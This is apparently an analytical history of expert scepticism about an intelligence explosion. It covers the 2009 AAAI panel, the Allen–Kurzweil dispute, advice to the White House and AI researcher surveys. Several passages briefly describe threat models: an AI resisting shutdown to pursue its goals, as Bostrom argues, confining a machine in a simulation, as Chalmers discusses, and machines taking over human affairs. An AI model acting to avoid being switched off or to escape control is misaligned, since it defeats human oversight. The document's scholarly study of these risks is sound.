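Horvitz and Selman published no vote count or probabilities, so readers cannot tell how much the panellists disagreed. Suppose that every member of a 25-person panel puts the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at 5 percent. In another panel of the same size, 20 members put it at 1 percent and five put it at 60 percent. The second panel's average is only 12.8 percent, so the chairs of either panel could honestly report overall scepticism. A government should want to know which panel it was hearing from, because a fifth of the second panel thinks the event more likely than not.

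The chairs also did not say what period their "low likelihood" covered. Few people would dispute that an intelligence explosion was unlikely within ten years of 2009, but the claim that one is unlikely within a century, or ever, needs a much stronger argument.

They did not supply such an argument. They recommended sharing with outsiders "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but never set that rationale out. The closest they came was a remark about the disappointing pace of AI, made while comparing their meeting with the one in 1975. Slow progress is a reason to expect human-level AI later, but it is a poor guide to what would happen once machines did the designing. A sceptic has to show that the machines' intelligence would grow slowly even then, as Thorstad later tried to do.

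The AI researcher Itamar Arel made a related criticism in the other appendix to the 2012 reprint. He thought the report reflected the disappointment and frustration of a field that had waited a long time for a breakthrough. He argued that without one, researchers inevitably think of AI in terms of the narrow systems they already have, but that a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future. He expected useful ideas to come from studying the brain, and gave the example of "deep machine learning", which processes information in layers. He warned that dismissing the prospect of human-level machines might be a mistake of historic proportions.

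By the time of his slides, Selman thought AI progress was accelerating dramatically, and he reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since the panel. The main reason was that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun worked on, had driven "blind" in 2005. The core ideas behind deep neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman acknowledged that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

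The panel's description of the pace was thus a poor guide even to the next five years. This shows that distinguished researchers could misjudge their own field over a short period, which is a reason to want their arguments as well as their conclusions. It does not refute the panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion, since human researchers, not self-improving machines, had made the advances Selman described. Horvitz, Selman and another panelist, Tom Dietterich, later signed an open letter on AI research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies.

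### The warning about malware

The panel did better on near-term dangers. Its members discussed how criminals, organisations and hostile governments might use advances in AI. The chairs knew of no such case yet, but they described how future viruses and worms could draw on many sources of information about people, study a person or organisation for a long time, and then secretly take harmful actions. They recommended starting work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before there was evidence that criminals were trying this.

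Unlike the verdict on the singularity, this warning came with an explanation of how the harm could come about, who might cause it and what researchers could do in advance. The chairs also applied a different standard of evidence. AI-driven malware had not yet appeared, and they regarded that as a reason to prepare early. A large-scale loss of control had not happened either, but the subgroup's advice was to tell people that it was unlikely. The chairs could reasonably have distinguished the two cases on the grounds that malware already existed and needed only to become cleverer, whereas an intelligence explosion required a kind of machine that nobody knew how to build, but they did not do so.

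The panel did recommend some technical work that would help with both problems. Verifying what a complex system will do would be useful whether or not its intelligence was growing quickly. The panel also wanted systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control smoothly back to a person. Waltz's subgroup asked what happens when machines appear to care about people without having feelings, and the members wanted to involve ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in such questions.

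At least one member took these nearer problems as the main lesson of the meeting. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about the dangers of new technologies, were far off in their predictions. He said the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of vast amounts of personal data. The newspaper also reported that the researchers had discussed threats to jobs, which the interim report did not mention.

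### The final report

In July 2009 The New York Times expected a report from the panel later that year. The chairs published an interim report in August and noted that the final one had not yet come out. The abstract of the 2012 reprint says the same, though the editors may have copied it. The AAAI's page about the panel still offers only the chairs' report and the slides from the July briefing, and Horvitz's own page about the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists no final report. The panel appears never to have published one. Members' notes and emails may record the arguments, the range of opinion and the work on timing, but outsiders have only the summary.

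Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that many of the panel's subjects would have been hard to address in a single setting. He therefore persuaded Stanford University to host a study that would produce a new assessment every five years for a century. His list of possible topics included the loss of control of AI systems, and he asked whether this could happen, how it might happen and what people could do to make it less likely. He still thought research might calm people by showing that what they feared was infeasible, but he now presented its feasibility as a question for researchers to answer.

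## How sceptical verdicts reached the press, other bodies and governments

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported the AAAI panel's suggestion that researchers should tell outsiders how unlikely an intelligence explosion was. Over the following years a software billionaire, two learned societies and the US government all published similar doubts. The order of events doesn't show that the panel influenced them, because people who read the same books can reach the same opinion separately, and most of these sceptics were answering either Kurzweil or, after 2014, Bostrom. Showing influence requires further evidence, such as a citation, a formal submission, or the same people serving on both bodies.

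### A special report and a headline

The engineers' professional body IEEE devoted the June 2008 issue of its magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, to the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette compared believers to people throughout history who have longed to escape death, and explained why people call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann challenged the idea of exponential technological growth. The article's subheading described the story of the singularity as "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

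The editors also gave space to believers. Gizmodo reprinted part of Vinge's essay, in which he imagined researchers working through variations of a theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He compared this to the Slammer worm of 2003, which showed how quickly malicious software can spread, and to early humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than any other animal could. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the same issue that machine minds might make the world economy double every few weeks. According to the announcement in Nanowerk News, the editors thought the singularity debate was "too rarely a real argument".

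The magazine also asked well-known scientists and technologists whether they expected a singularity. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic but said he did not know why. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in one, and pointed out that people had once imagined domed cities and commuting by jet pack just as vividly. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, argued that a computer that could design faster computers would speed up progress only for a while, because computers can only become so large and so fast. He thought engineers would reach the same limit a little sooner.

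Hawkins doubted the intelligence explosion, not the possibility of intelligent machines. His argument shows that the process must stop somewhere, which Chalmers also accepts. But Good's argument fails only if that limit is near human intelligence, and Hawkins doesn't show that it is. The survey is weak evidence of what engineers in general think, because the editors chose whom to ask.

A year later, Horvitz repeated a joke that Zorpette had printed, comparing singularity enthusiasts to believers in the Rapture. But Zorpette had presented it as an existing nickname, so Horvitz could have heard it elsewhere. The special report and the AAAI panel also began within months of each other, when Kurzweil's book was still recent. They are better evidence of shared irritation with Kurzweil than of one influencing the other.

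The AAAI panel reached most newspaper readers through John Markoff's article in The New York Times, which ran on the front page on Sunday 26 July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The headline misrepresented the panel's members, who mostly thought this fear was misplaced. In the article itself, Markoff reported more accurately that they largely discounted superintelligence and were more concerned about criminals, autonomous weapons and jobs.

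The timing added to the confusion because the chairs did not publish their interim report until August. In July, a reader who wanted to check the headline had only the slides from a conference briefing. A computer scientist who knew several of the panel's members wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that Markoff's article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". Horvitz's page on the AAAI study also lists a *New Scientist* article, published two days after Markoff's and titled "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" The panel wanted to calm the public. Its first publicity probably alarmed people who read only the headlines, although nobody appears to have tested this at the time.

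### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* linked the essay to the Singularity Summit, a conference due to open in New York that week. Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day. They denied that it would happen by 2045, Kurzweil's date. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

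1. A machine with human-level intelligence needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. Programmers can get this software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by designing something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain by 2045. Discoveries such as neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, come at irregular intervals, and brain science does not seem to be speeding up exponentially.
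4. Copying a brain requires much of the same knowledge, because even a perfect scan would not reveal how the parts behave.
5. AI researchers are a long way from designing an equivalent, and their progress is not reliably exponential either.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045, and so is any singularity that depends on it.

The "complexity brake" is the reason to expect slow progress in steps 3 and 5. The more scientists understand about a natural system, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, so each advance takes more work than the last. This is the reverse of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. To illustrate step 4, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also have to know how the parts work together.

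Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book apparently without reading it, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. The first of his two substantive points was that software improves too. He quoted a report by the US president's science advisers about a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this speedup and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, for a total of roughly 43 million.

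Kurzweil also answered Allen's claim that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose, which suggests that scientists must work out each one separately. He replied that the human genome, once compressed, contains only about 50 million bytes of information, about half of which concerns the brain. He argued that this is too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times, and scientists need only discover those patterns.

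Neither side proved its case. AI Impacts found that Allen had not given enough support for his claims about the pace of brain science and AI, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with him. It is also hard to derive a particular year from "progress is slow and there is far to go" without some measure of the speed and the distance. Later developments have weakened step 5 the most, because engineers have since built systems that converse and write computer programs by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first understanding the brain. This shows that the third route was more promising than Allen and Greaves thought, though it doesn't settle what will happen by 2045.

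Kurzweil's striking figures prove less than he wanted. The planning problem is a single well-defined task, so a large gain on it is weak evidence of how fast researchers will discover the principles of general intelligence. The size of the genome limits the length of the brain's instructions, but short instructions can still be very hard to work out from their results. The genome also doesn't contain what a brain learns after birth.

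The science writer Matt Ridley retold Allen's dispute with Kurzweil in a newspaper column about Kurzweil's next book, *How to Create a Mind* (2012). Ridley thought Kurzweil deserved a hearing because he had a better record than most at predicting technology.

The argument shows no obvious influence from the AAAI. It concerns neuroscience and the date of human-level AI, neither of which the panel's chairs discussed in detail. A personal connection came later, when Allen chose Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, to run the AI institute that Allen founded in 2014. In 2016 Etzioni polled the AAAI's Fellows about superintelligence.

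### From the AAAI panel to Stanford

The link to the AAAI panel is much clearer in the writing of Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had both sat on it. Dietterich was president of the AAAI by January 2015, when the two published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) during its annual meeting. It was a guest post for the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on research goals. Later that year they made their case in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

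Dietterich and Horvitz gave a reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which the panel's chairs had not done. They wrote that no one had yet examined the possibility in depth with formal methods, but that it ran counter to what computer scientists understand about computational complexity. This field studies how much more work an algorithm must do as its problem grows. Suppose adding one city to a delivery route doubles the time a computer needs to find the best route. A computer 1,000 times as fast could then handle only about ten more cities in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If designing minds is like this, each generation of better machines would gain less than the last.

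That is a serious argument against unlimited growth, but it has two gaps. The worst results in complexity theory usually apply to finding the perfect answer to the hardest cases, while engineers and brains generally make do with good answers to ordinary ones. The limits also apply to human designers, so they do not show that machines must stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that machines redesigning themselves might produce "significant jumps in competencies".

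They urged computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer problems:

- bugs in AI software, especially when a system meets a situation its designers did not expect
- cyberattacks, including attempts to change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine follows an instruction too literally, as when a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 125 miles an hour
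- shared control, since a pilot who has not been paying attention may handle an aircraft badly when the autopilot hands it back
- the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth

The third of these connects the two sides of the debate. Dietterich and Horvitz observed that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on the same failure. Research into what people intend, rather than what they literally say, could therefore help with both a car that drives recklessly and a far more capable machine. They also thought researchers should keep investigating any way people could lose control of AI, even if they judged the risk very small and distant, and asked for "deeper study" of superintelligence in particular. The Irish Times' short item *Where artificial intelligence currently stands* picked out bugs, cyberattacks and machines that nobody can override.

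Dietterich and Horvitz named the AAAI panel and its successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, as models of how to study such concerns. The Stanford study's first report came out in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-person group that wrote it. Five of its members (Stone, Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had been on the AAAI panel.

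Stone's group found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. The group was considering life in a typical North American city in 2030, so its finding was compatible with a singularity later in the century. It was more careful than the AAAI panel's chairs, who had called the radical outcomes unlikely without specifying a period. The shared membership shows a link between the two bodies, but it also means that their findings were not fully independent.

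### The advice to the White House

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for information about AI, and it received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded to study the dangers of superintelligence, published extracts from those that discussed safety or the long term. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) includes the following advice:

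| Respondent | Advice |
|---|---|
| AAAI (Stephen Smith) | Most AI researchers doubt the prospects of superintelligence; false fears should not hold back research |
| ACM's special interest group on AI (Sven Koenig) | A singularity is decades away and may never happen; exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears both do harm |
| US Chamber of Commerce (Tim Day) | Fears of rogue AI depend on the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient |
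| Niskanen Center, a think tank (Ryan Hagemann) | Officials should not discuss a runaway AI as though it were a known risk |
| Boeing (Manuel Beltran) | AGI has doubtful benefits and ominous consequences |
| MIRI (Andrew Critch) | Researchers need a theory of superintelligent machines before anyone tests one |
| Future of Humanity Institute (Nick Bostrom) | The government should support research on problems such as how to interrupt a machine that would rather continue |

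In the AAAI's advice, Smith called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and asked the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions, which could outpace human supervision. He thought that losing control of a superintelligence would be no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and that engineers already knew how to study this problem.

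In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that machines were very unlikely to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The Council described an intelligence explosion much as Good had and acknowledged that people might lose control of the result, but concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

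The Council's main reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term ones. The Council thought that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but that this concern should not be the main basis for policy. It also discussed milestones that might show that general AI was approaching.

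The Council wrote that private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away, but another chapter cited a survey in which half of the researchers gave it at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. For both the letter and the survey to be right, the chance would have to rise from "very unlikely" to about even in four years. The officials may have trusted other experts more, but the survey should have made them less confident about the date.

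President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but he saw some prudence in watching for signs of it. MIRI, which had most reason to object to a dismissal of superintelligence, called the Council's conclusions "very promising" because they recommended research on long-term capabilities. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the officials had recommended only weak transparency measures because they underestimated what AI would do. They asked for openness about systems that state and local governments run with federal money, while he wanted it for all advanced AI.

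### The opposing literature

While these sceptical statements accumulated, other writers were making the singularity a more respectable academic subject. Chalmers published his version of Good's argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and the journal published a special issue of replies in 2012. He divided the reasons an intelligence explosion might not happen into obstacles that would prevent machines from improving themselves and motives that would lead people or machines not to try. This allowed sceptics to defend specific objections rather than a general feeling that the idea was far-fetched. Chalmers also discussed keeping such a machine in a simulated world until people had studied it, but doubted that the confinement would last if the machine could communicate with them.

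In 2012 the publisher Springer reprinted the AAAI panel's text, Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, with responses by Itamar Arel and Vinge. Vinge contrasted the singularity with climate change, saying that nobody would need to "cry in the wilderness" to get people involved in the singularity.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience. He argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would usually have reasons to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. He also distinguished between fast and slow transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he called takeoffs, and thought a fast one would leave people little chance to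 correct mistakes.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Both chairs of the AAAI panel signed it, as did people who feared superintelligence. The accompanying list of research priorities covered employment, law and computer security before turning to long-term control. The section on control quoted the AAAI panel's sentence about "overall skepticism" and then its call for research on verifying how complex systems behave. The list thus used a sceptical verdict to support work that people worried about superintelligence also wanted.

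### Did the verdicts fix the research agenda?

The AAAI panel, Dietterich and Horvitz, and Smith's submission all encouraged researchers to work on near-term problems. The Stanford study's second report, in 2021, continued in this direction by naming disinformation and discrimination in medicine among the most pressing dangers of AI.

It is much harder to show that anyone chose a different project as a result. Researchers had other reasons to work on bugs and cyberattacks, since both already caused harm and companies and governments would pay for the work. The best evidence of an effect would be grant records showing that funding changed after a verdict, or testimony from researchers who gave up a subject because of one. The public record of the period contains more evidence of funders and researchers moving towards AI safety instead. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute 10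 million dollars for research on the subject. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by researchers at Google and elsewhere, treated failures that people fear in very advanced systems as practical questions about cleaning robots.

The two kinds of research never fully merged. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues still described a "growing divide" between people who concentrate on the short term and those who concentrate on the long term, and considered both essential. Two of Horvitz's co-authors, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, had also served on the AAAI panel. The sceptical verdicts probably strengthened a preference most researchers already had, but there is little sign that they created it or stopped work on the alternative.

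### Did they give governments a reason to wait?

This is the best-documented case. Two learned societies told the White House that most experts doubted superintelligence would arrive or thought it was decades away. Four months after the request for comments, the National Science and Technology Council decided that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The order of events and the similar language make some influence plausible. But the Council attributed its forecast to experts in the private sector, officials had held five public workshops of their own, and other respondents had given them the same advice. The published documents do not show whether the Council would have reached a different conclusion without the AAAI.

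The Council based its case for waiting partly on a low probability and partly on the claim that the right policies were almost the same whether or not a dangerous machine arrived. The low probability alone would have been a poor argument. Suppose that preparing early costs 1 billion dollars and would prevent 100 billion dollars of harm if the machine arrived. An official who puts the chance at only 5 percent should expect to lose 5 billion dollars by doing nothing, five times the cost of preparing.

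The claim is reasonable for computer security and basic safety research. It is much weaker for measures that are worthwhile only if machines become extremely capable, such as an international inspection system, which diplomats might need many years to negotiate. A government would have reason to begin early if it expected superintelligence in 20 years, but not if it thought superintelligence would never arrive. The dispute over dates therefore mattered more to policy than the Council acknowledged.

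Governments did not all respond to expert doubt in the same way. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the British government said it took the long-term risk of misaligned AGI seriously, but it proposed few measures specifically to address it. The American case is good evidence that officials used expert doubt to justify giving the issue a low priority, but weaker evidence that they would have acted without that doubt.

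### Did they provoke a literature in reply?

Vinge's and Arel's 2012 comments are clearly replies to the AAAI panel, since both men wrote them about its report. Kurzweil likewise replied directly to Allen. These pieces are short, and the longer works have other origins. Chalmers had known of the idea since the 1990s and wrote his paper after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak. He complained that academics had neglected the subject, but blamed this on its speculative flavour. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, long before the panel met.

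After 2014, believers influenced sceptics more often than the reverse. Dietterich and Horvitz cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when they described the fears they were answering, and Smith cited it to the White House as an example of the view that most AI researchers doubted. Bostrom had prompted the AAAI's leaders to publicly defend a scepticism that the panel's chairs had covered in a few paragraphs.

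## What surveys of AI researchers found about an intelligence explosion

In 2016 Stephen Smith told the White House, on behalf of the AAAI, that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. By then researchers had been polling one another for more than forty years, mostly about when machines would match human abilities. In the few polls about what would happen afterwards, the answers were more divided than Smith suggested.

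*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) described several early polls and reported a new one. AI Impacts then began a series of much larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the first, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the second and third. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The table gives the year in which people answered, and the latest answers are from 2024.

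| Year | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists (Michie) | Risk that intelligent machines eventually take over human affairs | About half said "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" |
| 2006 | 123 people at the AI@50 conference | Earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years: 41%. Never: 41% |
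| 2011 | 35 people at a conference in Oxford (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | Chance of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI | Medians 10% and 75% |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers (AI Impacts) | Whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct; chance that AI is vastly better than people 2 and 30 years after HLMI | Median "about even"; medians 10% and 50% |
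| 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | Median "about even"; medians 10% and 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | Median "about even"; medians 10% and 60% |
| 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2042 |

### The early polls

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published his poll in *Nature* in February 1973 and wrote that he had taken it the year before. He asked how long it would be before computers showed adult human-level intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, his graph shows 1 percent of answers at 10 years, 17 percent at 20 years, 19 percent at 50 years and 25 percent beyond that. These figures total only 62 percent, and Michie does not explain the rest in his brief account.

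He also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Many computer scientists evidently had such fears in 1972, though the chairs of the AAAI panel later associated them with novelists, futurists and the general public. The answers don't show how respondents thought a takeover would happen. Someone could have chosen "substantial" because they expected people to hand over important decisions to fairly ordinary computers, as Butler had feared.

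AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the workshop there that launched AI as a field. The audience included all the surviving participants of that workshop, along with graduate students and a few theorists. They voted on 39 multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published the results for three of the questions. Seven percent thought that machines might simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years, and 82 percent chose either "more than 50 years" or "never".

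The word "every" may partly explain the large vote for "never". Only 14 percent answered "never" when asked how soon scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Some people apparently expected machines to think like humans but lack some other human ability. Even so, the scepticism of the AAAI panel, which met less than three years later, would have seemed normal to this audience.

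Smaller polls at other conferences gave very different results. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI. The median answers were 2040 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for one that does research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom obtained a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. These results do not necessarily mean that researchers had changed their minds since 2006, because people at a conference about AGI are more likely than most to think that it is coming.

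### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom surveyed such groups separately, using the same questions. They defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts later did, requiring only that a machine match an ordinary person in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of existing by 2040, which matches the survey result the National Science and Technology Council quoted in 2016.

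The survey then asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how soon after that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The last column below shows the sum of the average probabilities each group gave to a bad and an extremely bad outcome for humanity.

| Group | Answers | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
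|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 21% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. The combined median probability of 75 percent supports this, but participants in the AGI conferences gave 42 percent of the answers, and the most cited authors gave it about even odds. All four groups thought a transition within two years unlikely. That result bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, because 30 years is long enough for human researchers to build a superintelligence by ordinary means, so a high probability over that period doesn't require Good's feedback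 loop.

The differences between the groups are also a reason for surveys to ask about doubt and fear separately. The philosophers and theorists, who were often critical of large claims about AI, expected HLMI eight years later than the AGI enthusiasts did and were much less confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Yet they were almost as worried about the outcome as the enthusiasts were, and considerably more worried than the most cited authors.

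The combined averages can also mislead, because a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest. For superintelligence within two years, the median was 10 percent but the mean was 19 percent. The paper recirculated as a preprint in 2025, but its survey answers date from 2012 and 2013, before most of the advances in neural networks that changed researchers' expectations.

### How the 2016 answers divide

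AI Impacts and its collaborators invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, a group not selected for any connection to the singularity. About a fifth of those they contacted replied, 352 people in all. Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys in the series, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the resulting paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

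The survey presented the case for an intelligence explosion as a short argument:

1. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.
2. Over a short period of less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

Respondents then said how likely they thought it was that the argument was "broadly correct", choosing one of five bands. The survey gave each person only some of the questions, and 232 people answered this one. A rough average comes from treating everyone in a band as if they had chosen its midpoint:

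| Answer | Share of respondents | Midpoint | Share × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 90% | 10.8 |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 70% | 11.9 |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 50% | 10.5 |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 30% | 7.2 |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 43.0 |

News reports could accurately summarise these results in at least three ways. Half of the researchers thought the argument was probably wrong (24 + 26 percent), half gave it at least roughly even odds (12 + 17 + 21 percent), and only 29 percent considered it likely. A headline based on any one of these figures would give readers a different impression of the profession, without showing how widely the answers were spread.

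The average of 43 percent could be anywhere from about 34 percent, if everyone meant the lowest figure in their band, to 53 percent, if everyone meant the highest. The bottom band also combines people who think the argument has a one in five chance of being right with people who think it is nonsense. Those two groups would probably disagree about whether a government should prepare for an intelligence explosion.

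Grace and colleagues later wrote that a majority had chosen "about even" or higher in every survey since 2016. In 2016 the margin can only have been a few people, because the rounded percentages split equally between those answers and the lower ones, and one percent of the 232 respondents is two or three people. The median answer that year was "about even", but it would have been "unlikely" if a few people had answered differently.

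These results fit poorly with the AAAI panel's report of "overall skepticism". About a quarter of the researchers were very sceptical, while a slightly larger group thought the argument was likely to be right. But the comparison isn't exact, because the researchers were considering what would happen if AI systems did nearly all research and development, and the panel may have doubted that they ever would. Someone might also accept the second step of the argument, that the feedback loop "could" speed up progress tenfold, without predicting that it would.

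### Two questions about speed

The survey's other two questions on the subject had respondents estimate probabilities. The median probability that global technological progress would increase dramatically was 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. The medians for AI being vastly better than humans at all tasks were 10 and 50 percent over the same periods.

On the first of these questions, a quarter of respondents put the chance of explosive progress within two years at 5 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 50 percent or more. Grace and colleagues summarised the answers by calling explosive progress "possible but improbable". This fits the two-year medians reasonably well, but not the thirty-year figures or the divided opinions about the argument.

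Researchers gave the argument about even odds but put the chance of explosive progress within two years at only 20 percent. These answers can be consistent, because the argument allows up to five years for the change. A researcher who expected technology to speed up tenfold in the fourth year would have reason to give a high answer to the first question and a low answer to the second. It is also easier to accept that something could happen than to predict that it will. In addition, the survey put the questions to different subsets of researchers, so the medians may not describe any one person's opinions.

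The respondents considered fast technological progress more likely than AI vastly superior to humans. That makes sense if progress depends on the number of researchers as well as their intelligence. A company with one machine as good as a human scientist could run a million copies of it, and these might transform technology even if none were superintelligent. The result would be something like Kurzweil's accelerating change, without the gap in intelligence that Good and Vinge described.

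All these questions assume that HLMI already exists, so the answers don't reflect any doubt about whether it will be built. The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, including AI researcher. For that job, the median answer was about 124 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in North America, 109 years among those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 80 years among those who had been undergraduates in Europe. Automated AI research is the first step in the argument for an intelligence explosion, so many respondents may have accepted that an explosion would follow from it but not expected one for generations.

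### The same questions after ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. ChatGPT's launch and much public discussion of AI came between the two. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were identical to the earlier ones. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but it found that researchers from the original two held very similar views to the whole sample.

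Researchers' forecasts for HLMI changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2016 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported the same chance by 2059, which the project later corrected to 2060. The 2023 respondents gave 2047.

Opinions about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between the two surveys. The median answer on whether the argument for one is correct remained "about even". The estimated chance of explosive technological progress stayed at 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. For vastly superior AI, the estimate stayed at 10 percent within two years and rose from 50 to 60 percent within thirty. Researchers had just seen AI improve faster than they expected and forecast HLMI sooner, but they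 did not expect a faster explosion once it arrived.

This stability is only limited evidence that opinions stayed the same. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 10 percent while many individual opinions shift. A median band 20 points wide can hide even larger shifts. Although 2,778 people took part in 2023, only about 300 answered each question about an explosion. The large sample makes the HLMI date more reliable, since 1,714 people estimated it, but does little for the explosion results.

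In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the two surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial credence. This is a better summary than either of the simple ones that the 2016 figures allow.

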